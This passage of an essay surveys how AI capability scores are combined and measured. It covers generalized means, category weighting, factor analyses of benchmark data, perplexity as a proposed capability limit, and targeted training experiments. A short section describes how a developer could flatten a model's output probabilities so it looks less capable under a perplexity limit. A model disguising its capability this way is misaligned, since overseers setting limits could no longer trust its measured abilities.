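### Fourati's stricter score

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects to the arithmetic rule in the ten-category AGI score because it lets excellent mathematics hide a complete lack of memory. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential category. In people, reasoning relies on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory, and in complex machines the weakest component often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point about machines and compare a mind to an engine whose most defective parts limit its power, but they still calculate the total by adding up the category scores.

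Fourati also cites the correlations between people's abilities, which are weaker support because they don't show what a machine needs.

Fourati doesn't pick a single value of p, but averages the overall score over all values from −1 to 1:

AUC = ½ × ∫ A(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve", because on a graph of A against p the integral is the area below the line. Applied to the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the method gives these results, in percent:

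| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 thus falls from 58% to 24%. To support the lower figure, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These scores are weak evidence because most of GPT-5's fall comes from its lack of lasting memory, which the ARC puzzles hardly test, and because any benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions.

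### What a score of zero does

In an arithmetic mean of ten categories, a zero in one category lowers the overall score by at most ten points. A generalized mean with exponent p = 0.5 lowers it further, giving 81% to a system with perfect scores in the other nine. At p = 0 or below, a single zero makes the overall score zero.

A funder who follows such a rule has no reason to improve anything except the category at zero. If several categories are at zero, improving only one of them leaves the overall score at zero. GPT-4 had four zeros, so under the geometric rule no project in a single category could have raised its score.

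To avoid this collapse, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Without that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%. Replacing each zero with one hundredth would give a geometric mean of 39% and an AUC of about 36%. Few tests are precise enough to distinguish one millionth of human ability from one hundredth.

The same sensitivity affects priorities. A system with no memory storage and perfect scores in the other nine categories would have an arithmetic score of 90% but an AUC of only about 38%. Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of zero. Its arithmetic score would be only 61%, but its AUC would be about 55%. Ranking this model above the system with no memory storage, despite its lower average, fits Fourati's argument. But a developer could also gain 12 points of AUC by raising the memory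 storage score from zero to 1%, which would hardly help a user.

Whether a profile contains a zero depends partly on how finely the scheme divides abilities. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero when long-term memory storage and retrieval are separate categories. If they were one category, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, the average of the two, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine categories would be 55%.

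Dividing the categories more finely produces even more zeros. When Fourati applied the geometric mean inside each category, using the original weights, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19% and its hearing score from 60% to about 1%. The hearing score fell so far because the model scored zero on speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment. A model that scores zero on rhythm can still transcribe a meeting, so in this case the geometric mean penalizes a weakness that doesn't limit the model's other abilities.

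Scores just above zero cause a similar problem. Fourati also tested the method on 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58% to 57% on the arithmetic mean of those scores, but Claude wins by 17% to 11% on the harmonic mean. A set of hard contest problems, on which Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%, contributes most to that reversal. Claude's 33-point lead on a test of understanding computer screens contributes less.

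### The case against equal weights

One can also keep the arithmetic mean and change the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that some abilities matter more because more depends on them. For example, a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds regards equal weighting as itself a strong claim, since it treats every ability as equally important.

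Reynolds would set each category's weight as

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

where g reflects how strongly the ability is tied to the general factor in human test scores, and s is a judgment about how much other abilities rely on it. Both are scaled to add up to 1 across the categories. Reynolds lets λ range from 0.6 to 0.9 and asks developers to report how much the total changes.

A sample set of weights gives reasoning 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and literacy 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. Memory storage therefore counts for less than its 10% under equal weights. Although the correction was motivated by missing memory, it raises the total for GPT-5, which lacks memory, from 58% to 65%.

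Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and open to revision. But the result points to a problem with using human data. Correlations between people's scores are weak evidence of what happens when an ability is completely absent, because almost everyone in the samples has some lasting memory. For AI, Reynolds also proposes getting better evidence by weakening one ability and measuring how far the others fall, or by strengthening it and seeing whether the system becomes more reliable.

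In the worked example, the weights would matter much less than p. The largest of Reynolds's sample weights is 2.3 times the smallest, whereas switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic rule multiplies the relative value of a point in memory by 81. Under the arithmetic rule, a funder would have to weight memory more than 20 times as heavily as vision to justify paying 20 times as much for it.

The two choices are related, however. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* stresses that a sensible weight depends on the range of scores being compared. A weight of 10% for memory may be reasonable when all the systems score between 60% and 90%, but far too low when one system remembers nothing. Setting p below 1 makes this adjustment automatically, because each point counts for more as the score falls.

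### Do real tasks need every ability at once?

The right value of p depends on the tasks a system is meant to do. Suppose that a task has three independent steps, which rely on mathematics, vision and memory and succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The whole task succeeds

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 5.4%

of the time. One more point in memory adds 0.54 percentage points, and one more point in mathematics adds 0.06. The ratio is 9 to 1, the same as under the geometric rule, so tasks of this kind would justify a p close to 0.

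Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested whether language models' abilities combine in this way. They gave 11 fairly small models 1,040 planning problems under several conditions and compared statistical explanations of the results. In one kind, a strong ability could make up for a weak one. In another, each ability had its own chance of success, and the chances were multiplied together.

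Multiplying the scores for two abilities gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. The first ability is working out what a single action does, and the second is identifying which situations a plan can reach or must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but not the second, a difference that an average score would hide from a funder. Multiplying had a modest practical advantage, correctly predicting success or failure for 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% when the abilities could offset each other.

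A simpler test is to give a model several instructions at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 requirements, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent and that only better performance on individual requirements helped much.

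However, multiplication alone doesn't explain the numbers, since eight independent chances of 41% would give a success rate of only 0.08%. The average combines very different models, and some tended to meet all of a prompt's requirements or none. Across all prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual requirements and passed 39.4% of prompts completely. For such a model, addressing a common cause of failure may help more than improving the weakest skill.

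*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of broader abilities, such as coding with reasoning or image recognition with reasoning. It compared 17 models from 2024 on tasks that required one ability and tasks that required two. Of 58 scores on the combined tasks, 38 were lower than both scores for the separate abilities, and the other 20 fell between them, closer to the weaker one. When Zhong and colleagues used prompts to change one ability at a time, improving the weaker one raised the combined score most.

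This supports spending on weaknesses, but a generalized mean can never be lower than the lowest score, so no value of p can reproduce those 38 results. Either the combined tasks were harder in other ways, or combining abilities is a separate skill. If it is a separate skill, a funder who supports work only on individual categories will miss it.

### Estimates from economics

Economists use the same formula to describe how the tasks in an economy combine into total output. They call a task a weak link if poor performance on it limits the output of everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the relationship with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. It corresponds to

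p = (σ − 1)/σ

so σ = 0.5 gives the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.3, which makes p about −2.3. In the worked example, a point in memory would then be worth about 1,500 times a point in mathematics.

They base their assumption on estimates of how easily machines replace workers. These estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat them as an upper limit for tasks. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this decline if more computing cannot replace the other things a business needs.

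*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution in the US economy, which corresponds to values of p from about −1.2 to −0.14. A point in memory is worth about 126 times as much as a point in mathematics when p is −1.2, and about 12 times as much when p is −0.14. If a point in memory also costs 20 times as much, the funder should pay for it in the first case but not in the second.

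Even a precise estimate for the economy wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI system's abilities. A company can give a person the step that AI does badly, which reduces the effect of the AI's weakness. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses one fixed number for how well AI and human labor substitute for each other, which its documentation calls a simplification of richer patterns that change over time.

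How easily one task can substitute for another can also determine whether gaps shrink or grow. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using machines for a task produces data that makes them better at it. When tasks are poor substitutes, investment tends to go to those with little data. When they are close enough substitutes, it can go to tasks that already have plenty, which then produce more data and attract more investment. How close is close enough depends on how quickly the returns to extra data diminish.

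### When one ability stands in for another

A long context window can partly substitute for lasting memory. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain from experience by keeping its full history in context. If that fraction held in general, GPT-5's effective score for memory storage would be 25%, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero. But the fraction surely depends on how long the work lasts.

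Reynolds suggests measuring this dependence by repeating the tests with the aid reduced and then removed. In one hypothetical case, a model's retrieval score falls from 80% to 45% and then to 20%, which suggests that the context window was making up for an ability the model lacked. In another, the score falls only to 70% and then to 65%. Reynolds would base the score on the reduced conditions. This is sensible for judging the model itself, but a funder interested in practical use should count an aid that will always be available.

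A context window can partly replace memory, but neither can replace vision, so a single p cannot describe both relationships. In Jones and Tonetti's two-layer model, machines and workers can replace each other within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. An AI score could likewise combine memory and its aids using a p near 1, then combine the result with vision and reasoning using a lower p.

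For some risks, p should be above 1, so that strengths count for more than weaknesses. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damage to a single link can be very costly, and that someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system. If a threat needs only one outstanding ability, the AI's weak vision or memory offers little protection. With p = 2, a point in mathematics is worth nine times a point in memory, so a safety institute would watch mathematics most closely, although a laboratory using the harmonic rule would have least reason to invest in it.

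## Whether the categories match how AI models differ

Any rule for combining category scores assumes that a model can be strong in one category and weak in another. If the models that lead in mathematics also lead in everything else, ten scores contain little more information than one. Researchers have tested this by analyzing many models' scores on many tests to find the dimensions along which the models differ. They often find one dominant dimension. In one direct test, categories from human psychology predicted scores no better than random groups of tasks did. Neither result means that AI has only one gap that a single remedy would close.

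### From correlations to dimensions

Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, also works with AI models in place of people. Suppose many models take two coding tests and two vision tests. The two coding scores correlate at 0.8, as do the two vision scores. Each coding score correlates at 0.6 with each vision score.

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, and then for further sums that capture as much as possible of the remaining variation. In this example, the first component gives all four tests equal weight. If each test has a variance of 1 and the squared weights add up to 1, the first component has a variance of

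1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0

which is 75% of the total of 4. The second component adds the coding scores and subtracts the vision scores. Its variance is

1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6

or 15% of the total. The other 10% comes from differences between tests of the same kind.

Factor analysis first sets aside the variance specific to each test, here 20%. The general dimension accounts for 88% of the remaining "common" variance, which is a larger share than it has of the total variance in the same data. The same correlations also fit two factors, one for coding and one for vision, that have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. These data therefore can't be used to tell whether models differ in one general ability plus a contrast between coding and vision, or in two abilities that tend to improve together.

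Analysts also have to decide how many dimensions to keep. Under a common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a component only if its variance is larger than that of the matching component in random data of the same size. In random scores from a large number of models, each of the four components would have a variance of about 1. The rule would therefore discard the second component, which has a variance of 0.6, and leave one dimension, even though the example assumes that coding and vision are distinct abilities.

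### One dominant dimension

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and scores on all ten benchmarks correlated strongly with it.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of its benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or long tasks with software tools. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu set the hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, and two of the five predictions failed.

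| Prediction | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor accounts for more than 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The first factor follows release date, which explains at least 30% of its variation | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the effect of release date lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Parallel analysis kept only one factor | No |
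| Several factors predict economic scores better than a single index does | Typical error fell from 0.474 to 0.433 | Yes |

The narrow miss on the third prediction means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. The data are compatible with no drop and with a drop more than twice as large as Zhu predicted.

The last two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The second component had a variance of 0.91 and needed 1.57 to count as a dimension. As in the four-test example, a real second ability can fall below that threshold if it is strongly correlated with the first, and still improve predictions a little. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain also appeared on the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a specifically economic ability.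 It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

Both analyses left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, which Zhu dropped from the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. The analyses were therefore unlikely to find a separate vision dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues' tests suggest that one exists. They gave ten models three tests from clinical psychology in text and image versions, and the models did consistently better with text. In one image version of a spatial search task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. Scores on visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks, but 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, although only six models had both of those scores.

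Epoch AI's capability scale starts from the assumption of one dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit above the difficulty and the slope is 2, it scores about 88%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gave a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of this capability measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

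Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities, but they assumed it could to see how well the assumption would work. The formula did fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

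Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same contrast in a principal component analysis of similar data. The first component captures only about half of the variance in a collection of benchmarks that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. Models that score high on the second component tend to be strong on long agentic tasks and weak on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The component was barely larger than one would expect from noise, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding, so it probably reflects what a company chose to work on.

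Categories such as coding and mathematics carry a little information of their own. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the tests in the four-test example had these correlations, the first component would account for 79% of the variance, almost exactly Zhu's figure.

### Human categories against random groups

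Epoch's categories are everyday subject labels. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested categories from cognitive psychology, which are closer to those of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues. Hou and colleagues adapted 13 psychological tasks to text, sorted them into five groups by their origins in psychology, and gave them to 54 open-weight (downloadable) models from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen.

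| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits; spotting a letter that matches one from two or three steps earlier; recalling letters while checking sums |
| Cognitive control | Naming a color while ignoring a conflicting word; responding to a central arrow among distracting ones; withholding a response on cue |
| Episodic memory | Recalling a word list; telling studied words from related ones; remembering who said what |
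| Social reasoning | Following a character's false belief; following beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence in an answer; betting on an answer |

If these groups correspond to abilities that models have, a model's scores on two working memory tasks should help to predict its score on the third. To test this, Hou and colleagues built two predictors of each task score using all but one family of models, then applied them to the family left out, repeating this for each family. The first predictor used only a model's general level, measured by the first principal component of the other 12 tasks. The second also used the model's average on the other tasks in the same group, after removing the part that its general level explained.

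Adding the groups reduced the error by 3%, from 1.563 to 1.515, with a 95% interval from a 5.9% increase to a 6.0% reduction. To test whether this gain came from the psychological grouping, Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. The predictions were at least as good in 14.6% of these groupings, so the psychological groups were not significantly better than chance by the usual 5% standard.

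To check whether their negative result could be due to insensitive tests, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as they are in people. In 97 of the sets, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one, so the comparison with random groups was sensitive enough. The interval around the gain excluded zero in only 26 sets, so it was much less sensitive.

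The correlations are consistent with the prediction test. Among the models, tasks from the same group were no more correlated than tasks from different groups. Among 345 people who took five of the tasks, same-group correlations were higher by 0.16 on average. However, the difference between people and models is uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

Hou and colleagues also tried grouping the tasks by the form of the answer, and by the correlations in the families used to build the prediction, but neither grouping gave a reliable gain. The models still differed in several ways that neither size nor the psychological labels accounted for. The first component explained 39% of the variance, far less than in the studies of ordinary benchmarks, and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

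One likely reason is that a task can measure something different in a model than in a person. In the digit task, models got 75% of nine-digit lists right, compared with 33% for people. When they had to reverse three-digit lists, models got 61% right and people got 96%. The digits stayed in the model's context window, so the task tested copying and reversing more than memory. In the color-naming task, a conflicting word lowered the models' accuracy from 93% to 56% and people's from 98% to 93%. The effect was much smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters.

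The metacognition results show how a misleading label could lead a laboratory to fund the wrong research. Models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Hou and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which was 57% for models and 71% for people. When they replaced stated confidence with the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, the figure rose to 76% in the 41 models with enough data. A laboratory that saw only the low score might pay for data to teach self-monitoring, when it needed to train the model to report the information already in its probabilities.

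Results on the betting task were even worse, with 37 of the 54 models always making the same bet. One of them, Gemma3 27B, always bet low even though it classified 87% of the items correctly. When Hou and colleagues changed which label stood for the high bet, most of the models they retested kept choosing the same label on at least 90% of bets, so their scores reflected a preference for a label more than confidence.

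CogBattery's findings may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, because it tested no closed models, its largest model has 141 billion parameters, and only three models reasoned at length before answering. All the tasks were in text, and most kept earlier material visible, so the results don't show whether memory is a separate ability in a system that has to retain information by itself. The human data came from earlier studies that didn't use the text versions. Hou and colleagues also caution that although the psychological groups didn't beat random groups, this doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. Still, anyone who averages scores from several tasks under a heading such as "working memory" now needs to show that the average predicts something a general score doesn't.

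### Other ways to find more than one dimension

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many more dimensions in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, where they tested 60 models on 44 language tasks and identified eight factors. Their count is higher partly because they chose the number of factors to account for 85% of the variance, a more lenient rule than parallel analysis.

Maimon and colleagues' factors do not match the usual labels for tests. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA fell under a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under one for understanding long documents. A mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries, perhaps because both require exactness. A funder who sorted these tests by subject or format would have grouped them wrongly.

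Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built a model that treats size as a separate influence on each ability and converts each score s to

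ln(s / (1 − s))

The conversion stretches differences near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95% to 99% counts about four times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. The dominant factor split into three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

However, the conversion produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any adjustment for size. The split therefore reflects the scoring scale more than size. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share to about 92%. Kearns's model also predicted scores on left-out tasks better than a model based on principal components on 12 of 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce.

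The content of the three factors also doesn't show whether they are three abilities or three levels of difficulty. The first covers counting and simple parsing, which even fairly small models can do. The second includes sarcasm and causal judgment. The third covers keeping track of changes over many steps, which mainly the largest models can do.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method whose categories describe what each question demands and aren't derived from differences between models. Its 18 scales, most of which cover mental abilities and kinds of knowledge, run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A question about a story in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved a marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o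 rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A funder wants this kind of diagnosis from a list of gaps.

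To make more exact predictions, the researchers trained a simple program for each model that used a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They then took pairs of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, and checked how often the program gave the first a higher chance. The programs did so 84% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks, and 75% on new benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

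These results are good evidence that detailed ratings of tasks help to predict where a model will fail, but weaker evidence for these particular 18 categories. Six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, and the ratings include a question's length and how unusual it is, neither of which is a mental ability. When the ADeLe Team later compared its scales with the OECD's, it wrote that "the initial choice is not that relevant" as long as researchers test how well a set of categories predicts real results.

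Hou and colleagues compared models and found that the labels on whole tasks added nothing reliable, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared questions and found that a model's successes depend on what each question demands. The ADeLe and CogBattery findings can both be true if a model has definite limits on several scales and those limits tend to rise together from one model to the next.

The demand ratings also suggest that the tests help create the dominant dimension. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam, which its designers present as a test of logical reasoning, also demands considerable ability on most of the other scales. Scores on tests with such mixed demands will correlate highly even if the underlying abilities are distinct, and averaging more of these tests won't separate the abilities.

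### What a dominant factor cannot reveal

Factor analysis describes how the models in a sample differ, so it can't reveal an ability that they all lack. Suppose that researchers add a test of lasting memory to the four tests of coding and vision, and every model scores zero. The new test has no variance, so its correlation with the others is undefined, and the researchers have to leave it out. The first component still accounts for 75% of the variance, and the analysis doesn't show the models' most serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for memory storage.

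The ADeLe Team makes this argument and adds that an ability every model has in equal measure won't appear as a factor either. Human abilities are stable enough for researchers to find similar factors in different decades, but the population of AI models changes within months. A factor can appear when a few companies begin to train models for an ability and disappear when the others catch up.

Including people in the sample reveals gaps that models share. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and hardly better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore adds nine human reference groups, from average adults to committees of experts, and fits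 four dimensions. These correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-dimensional model predicted scores withheld from the fitting far better than a single scale did.

By late August 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The details are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model usually improve. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average people on the puzzles. It is more certain that people and models can't be placed on one scale, because this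 is plain from the raw scores.

A dominant factor also doesn't show that one remedy will close every gap. Suppose a company has one team working on coding and another on vision, and each team adds 20 points to its score with every generation of models. The two scores will be perfectly correlated, and a factor analysis will find a single factor. But if the company disbands the vision team, the vision score will stop improving.

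A shared trend of this kind does explain some of the dominant dimension. Zhu's first factor follows release date closely, and Kearns found that removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Newer and larger models have usually had more data, more computing power and more work in every area at once. The remaining correlations are still substantial and could reflect either a common ability or other investments that companies make together.

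Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and raising it improves everything, so categories would be of little use for allocating money. In a contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and companies pay for the work. Models would then stay weak in any category that nobody funds. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

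Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles support the same conclusion. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step did better in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Even small models trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning did better in these areas, though they remained weak in knowledge. Larger size and step-by-step reasoning therefore had different effects on different scales, which wouldn't happen if there were only one ability to improve. The comparison covers just 15 models that differ in many other respects, so an experiment that changed one model's training and measured all the scales would be far more convincing.

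A buyer can still use a general score to judge roughly which of two models is stronger, and a test designer can use it to see when a new benchmark repeats what others already measure. The score is a poor guide for allocating a research budget, because the gaps that matter most may barely vary between models.

### Perplexity as a single yardstick

Whether one number is enough became a policy issue in late 2026. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

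Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower values are better. The measure needs no list of categories or human graders, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a set of exam questions.

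Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together on the problem, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The evidence on how models differ supports the first objection. Perplexity probably tracks the dominant dimension well among similarly trained models, because size and training data affect both. It is less suited to measuring the remaining differences, such as skill at long tasks. Reinforcement learning can improve that skill without making a model better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could still use it to make its models more capable.

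A developer could also game the measure without much difficulty. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 80% every time has a perplexity of 1.25. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the same word gets 50%, the perplexity rises to 2. The model still ranks that word first and can do the same work, but it looks less capable and stays further below the limit.

Equal steps on any single scale also need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, makes this point about benchmark scores, ratings based on wins against other models, and Epoch's index. This matters little for ranking models but more for setting a limit, because the companies would have to know what a model can do at the chosen value. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into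 computer systems, so a limit meant to prevent hacking would still need a separate test of that ability.

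## Training experiments that direct data at diagnosed weaknesses

Researchers can train the same model in two separate runs with equal amounts of data, choosing the data for one run based on a diagnosis of the model's weaknesses and for the other in some other way. This tests the value of allocating effort by category more directly than comparing finished models does. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small models. Targeted data usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but two teams found that it did no better than random selection.

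### A tree built from test questions

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answers 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships. An overall score hides this difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, presented a program that finds such weak spots automatically. It builds a tree of capabilities in four stages:

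1. A language model reads each test question and writes a short description of the ability it requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every question has its own branch. At each split it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the questions most clearly.
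4. Working upward from the individual questions, a language model writes a description of each branch that covers everything below it.

The categories therefore come from the benchmark rather than from a theory of intelligence, so the tree can't include an ability that no question tests.

The developer sets an accuracy threshold, such as 60%, and the program looks for branches where the model scores significantly lower. If the model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, the branch is probably weak, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low only about 3% of the time. Five out of ten is little evidence of weakness, because the same model would score that low 37% of the time. The program reports a branch only if all its larger sub-branches are also weak. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in basic operations, the program moves down the tree and may report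 only abstract algebra. Because the program tests so many branches, some will look weak by chance, and Zeng and colleagues leave the developer to allow for this when setting the threshold.

They then used the diagnosis to generate training data, and compared it with three other kinds of guidance:

- a general description of what the benchmark tests, such as "mathematical reasoning";
- TextDiff, in which a language model compares failed questions with solved ones and suggests weaknesses;
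- QualEval, which sorts the questions into a single-level list of capabilities, from which the researchers took the lowest-scoring ones.

Each strategy produced the same number of training questions, and the same language model wrote all the questions and answers. For each new question, the model received five examples from the "profiling set", the part of the benchmark used for the diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for MATH and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a test of data science programming, and repeated each training run five times.

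EvalTree's data improved accuracy the most on both benchmarks. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times as large as with the general description. That ratio would be the same whether general data added two points and targeted data added five, or general data added 0.2 and targeted data added 0.5.

EvalTree's data did slightly better than an equal number of questions taken directly from the profiling set, even though those questions came from the same source as the final test. Developers who collect new data rarely have such a close match. The small difference suggests that a good diagnosis can make up for the lack of one, although Zeng and colleagues include the result only for reference.

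The comparison with QualEval is the most informative about classification, because both methods sort the questions into categories and had the same budget. The tree did better, which suggests that varying the level of detail helps, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

### The topic of a question and the missing skill

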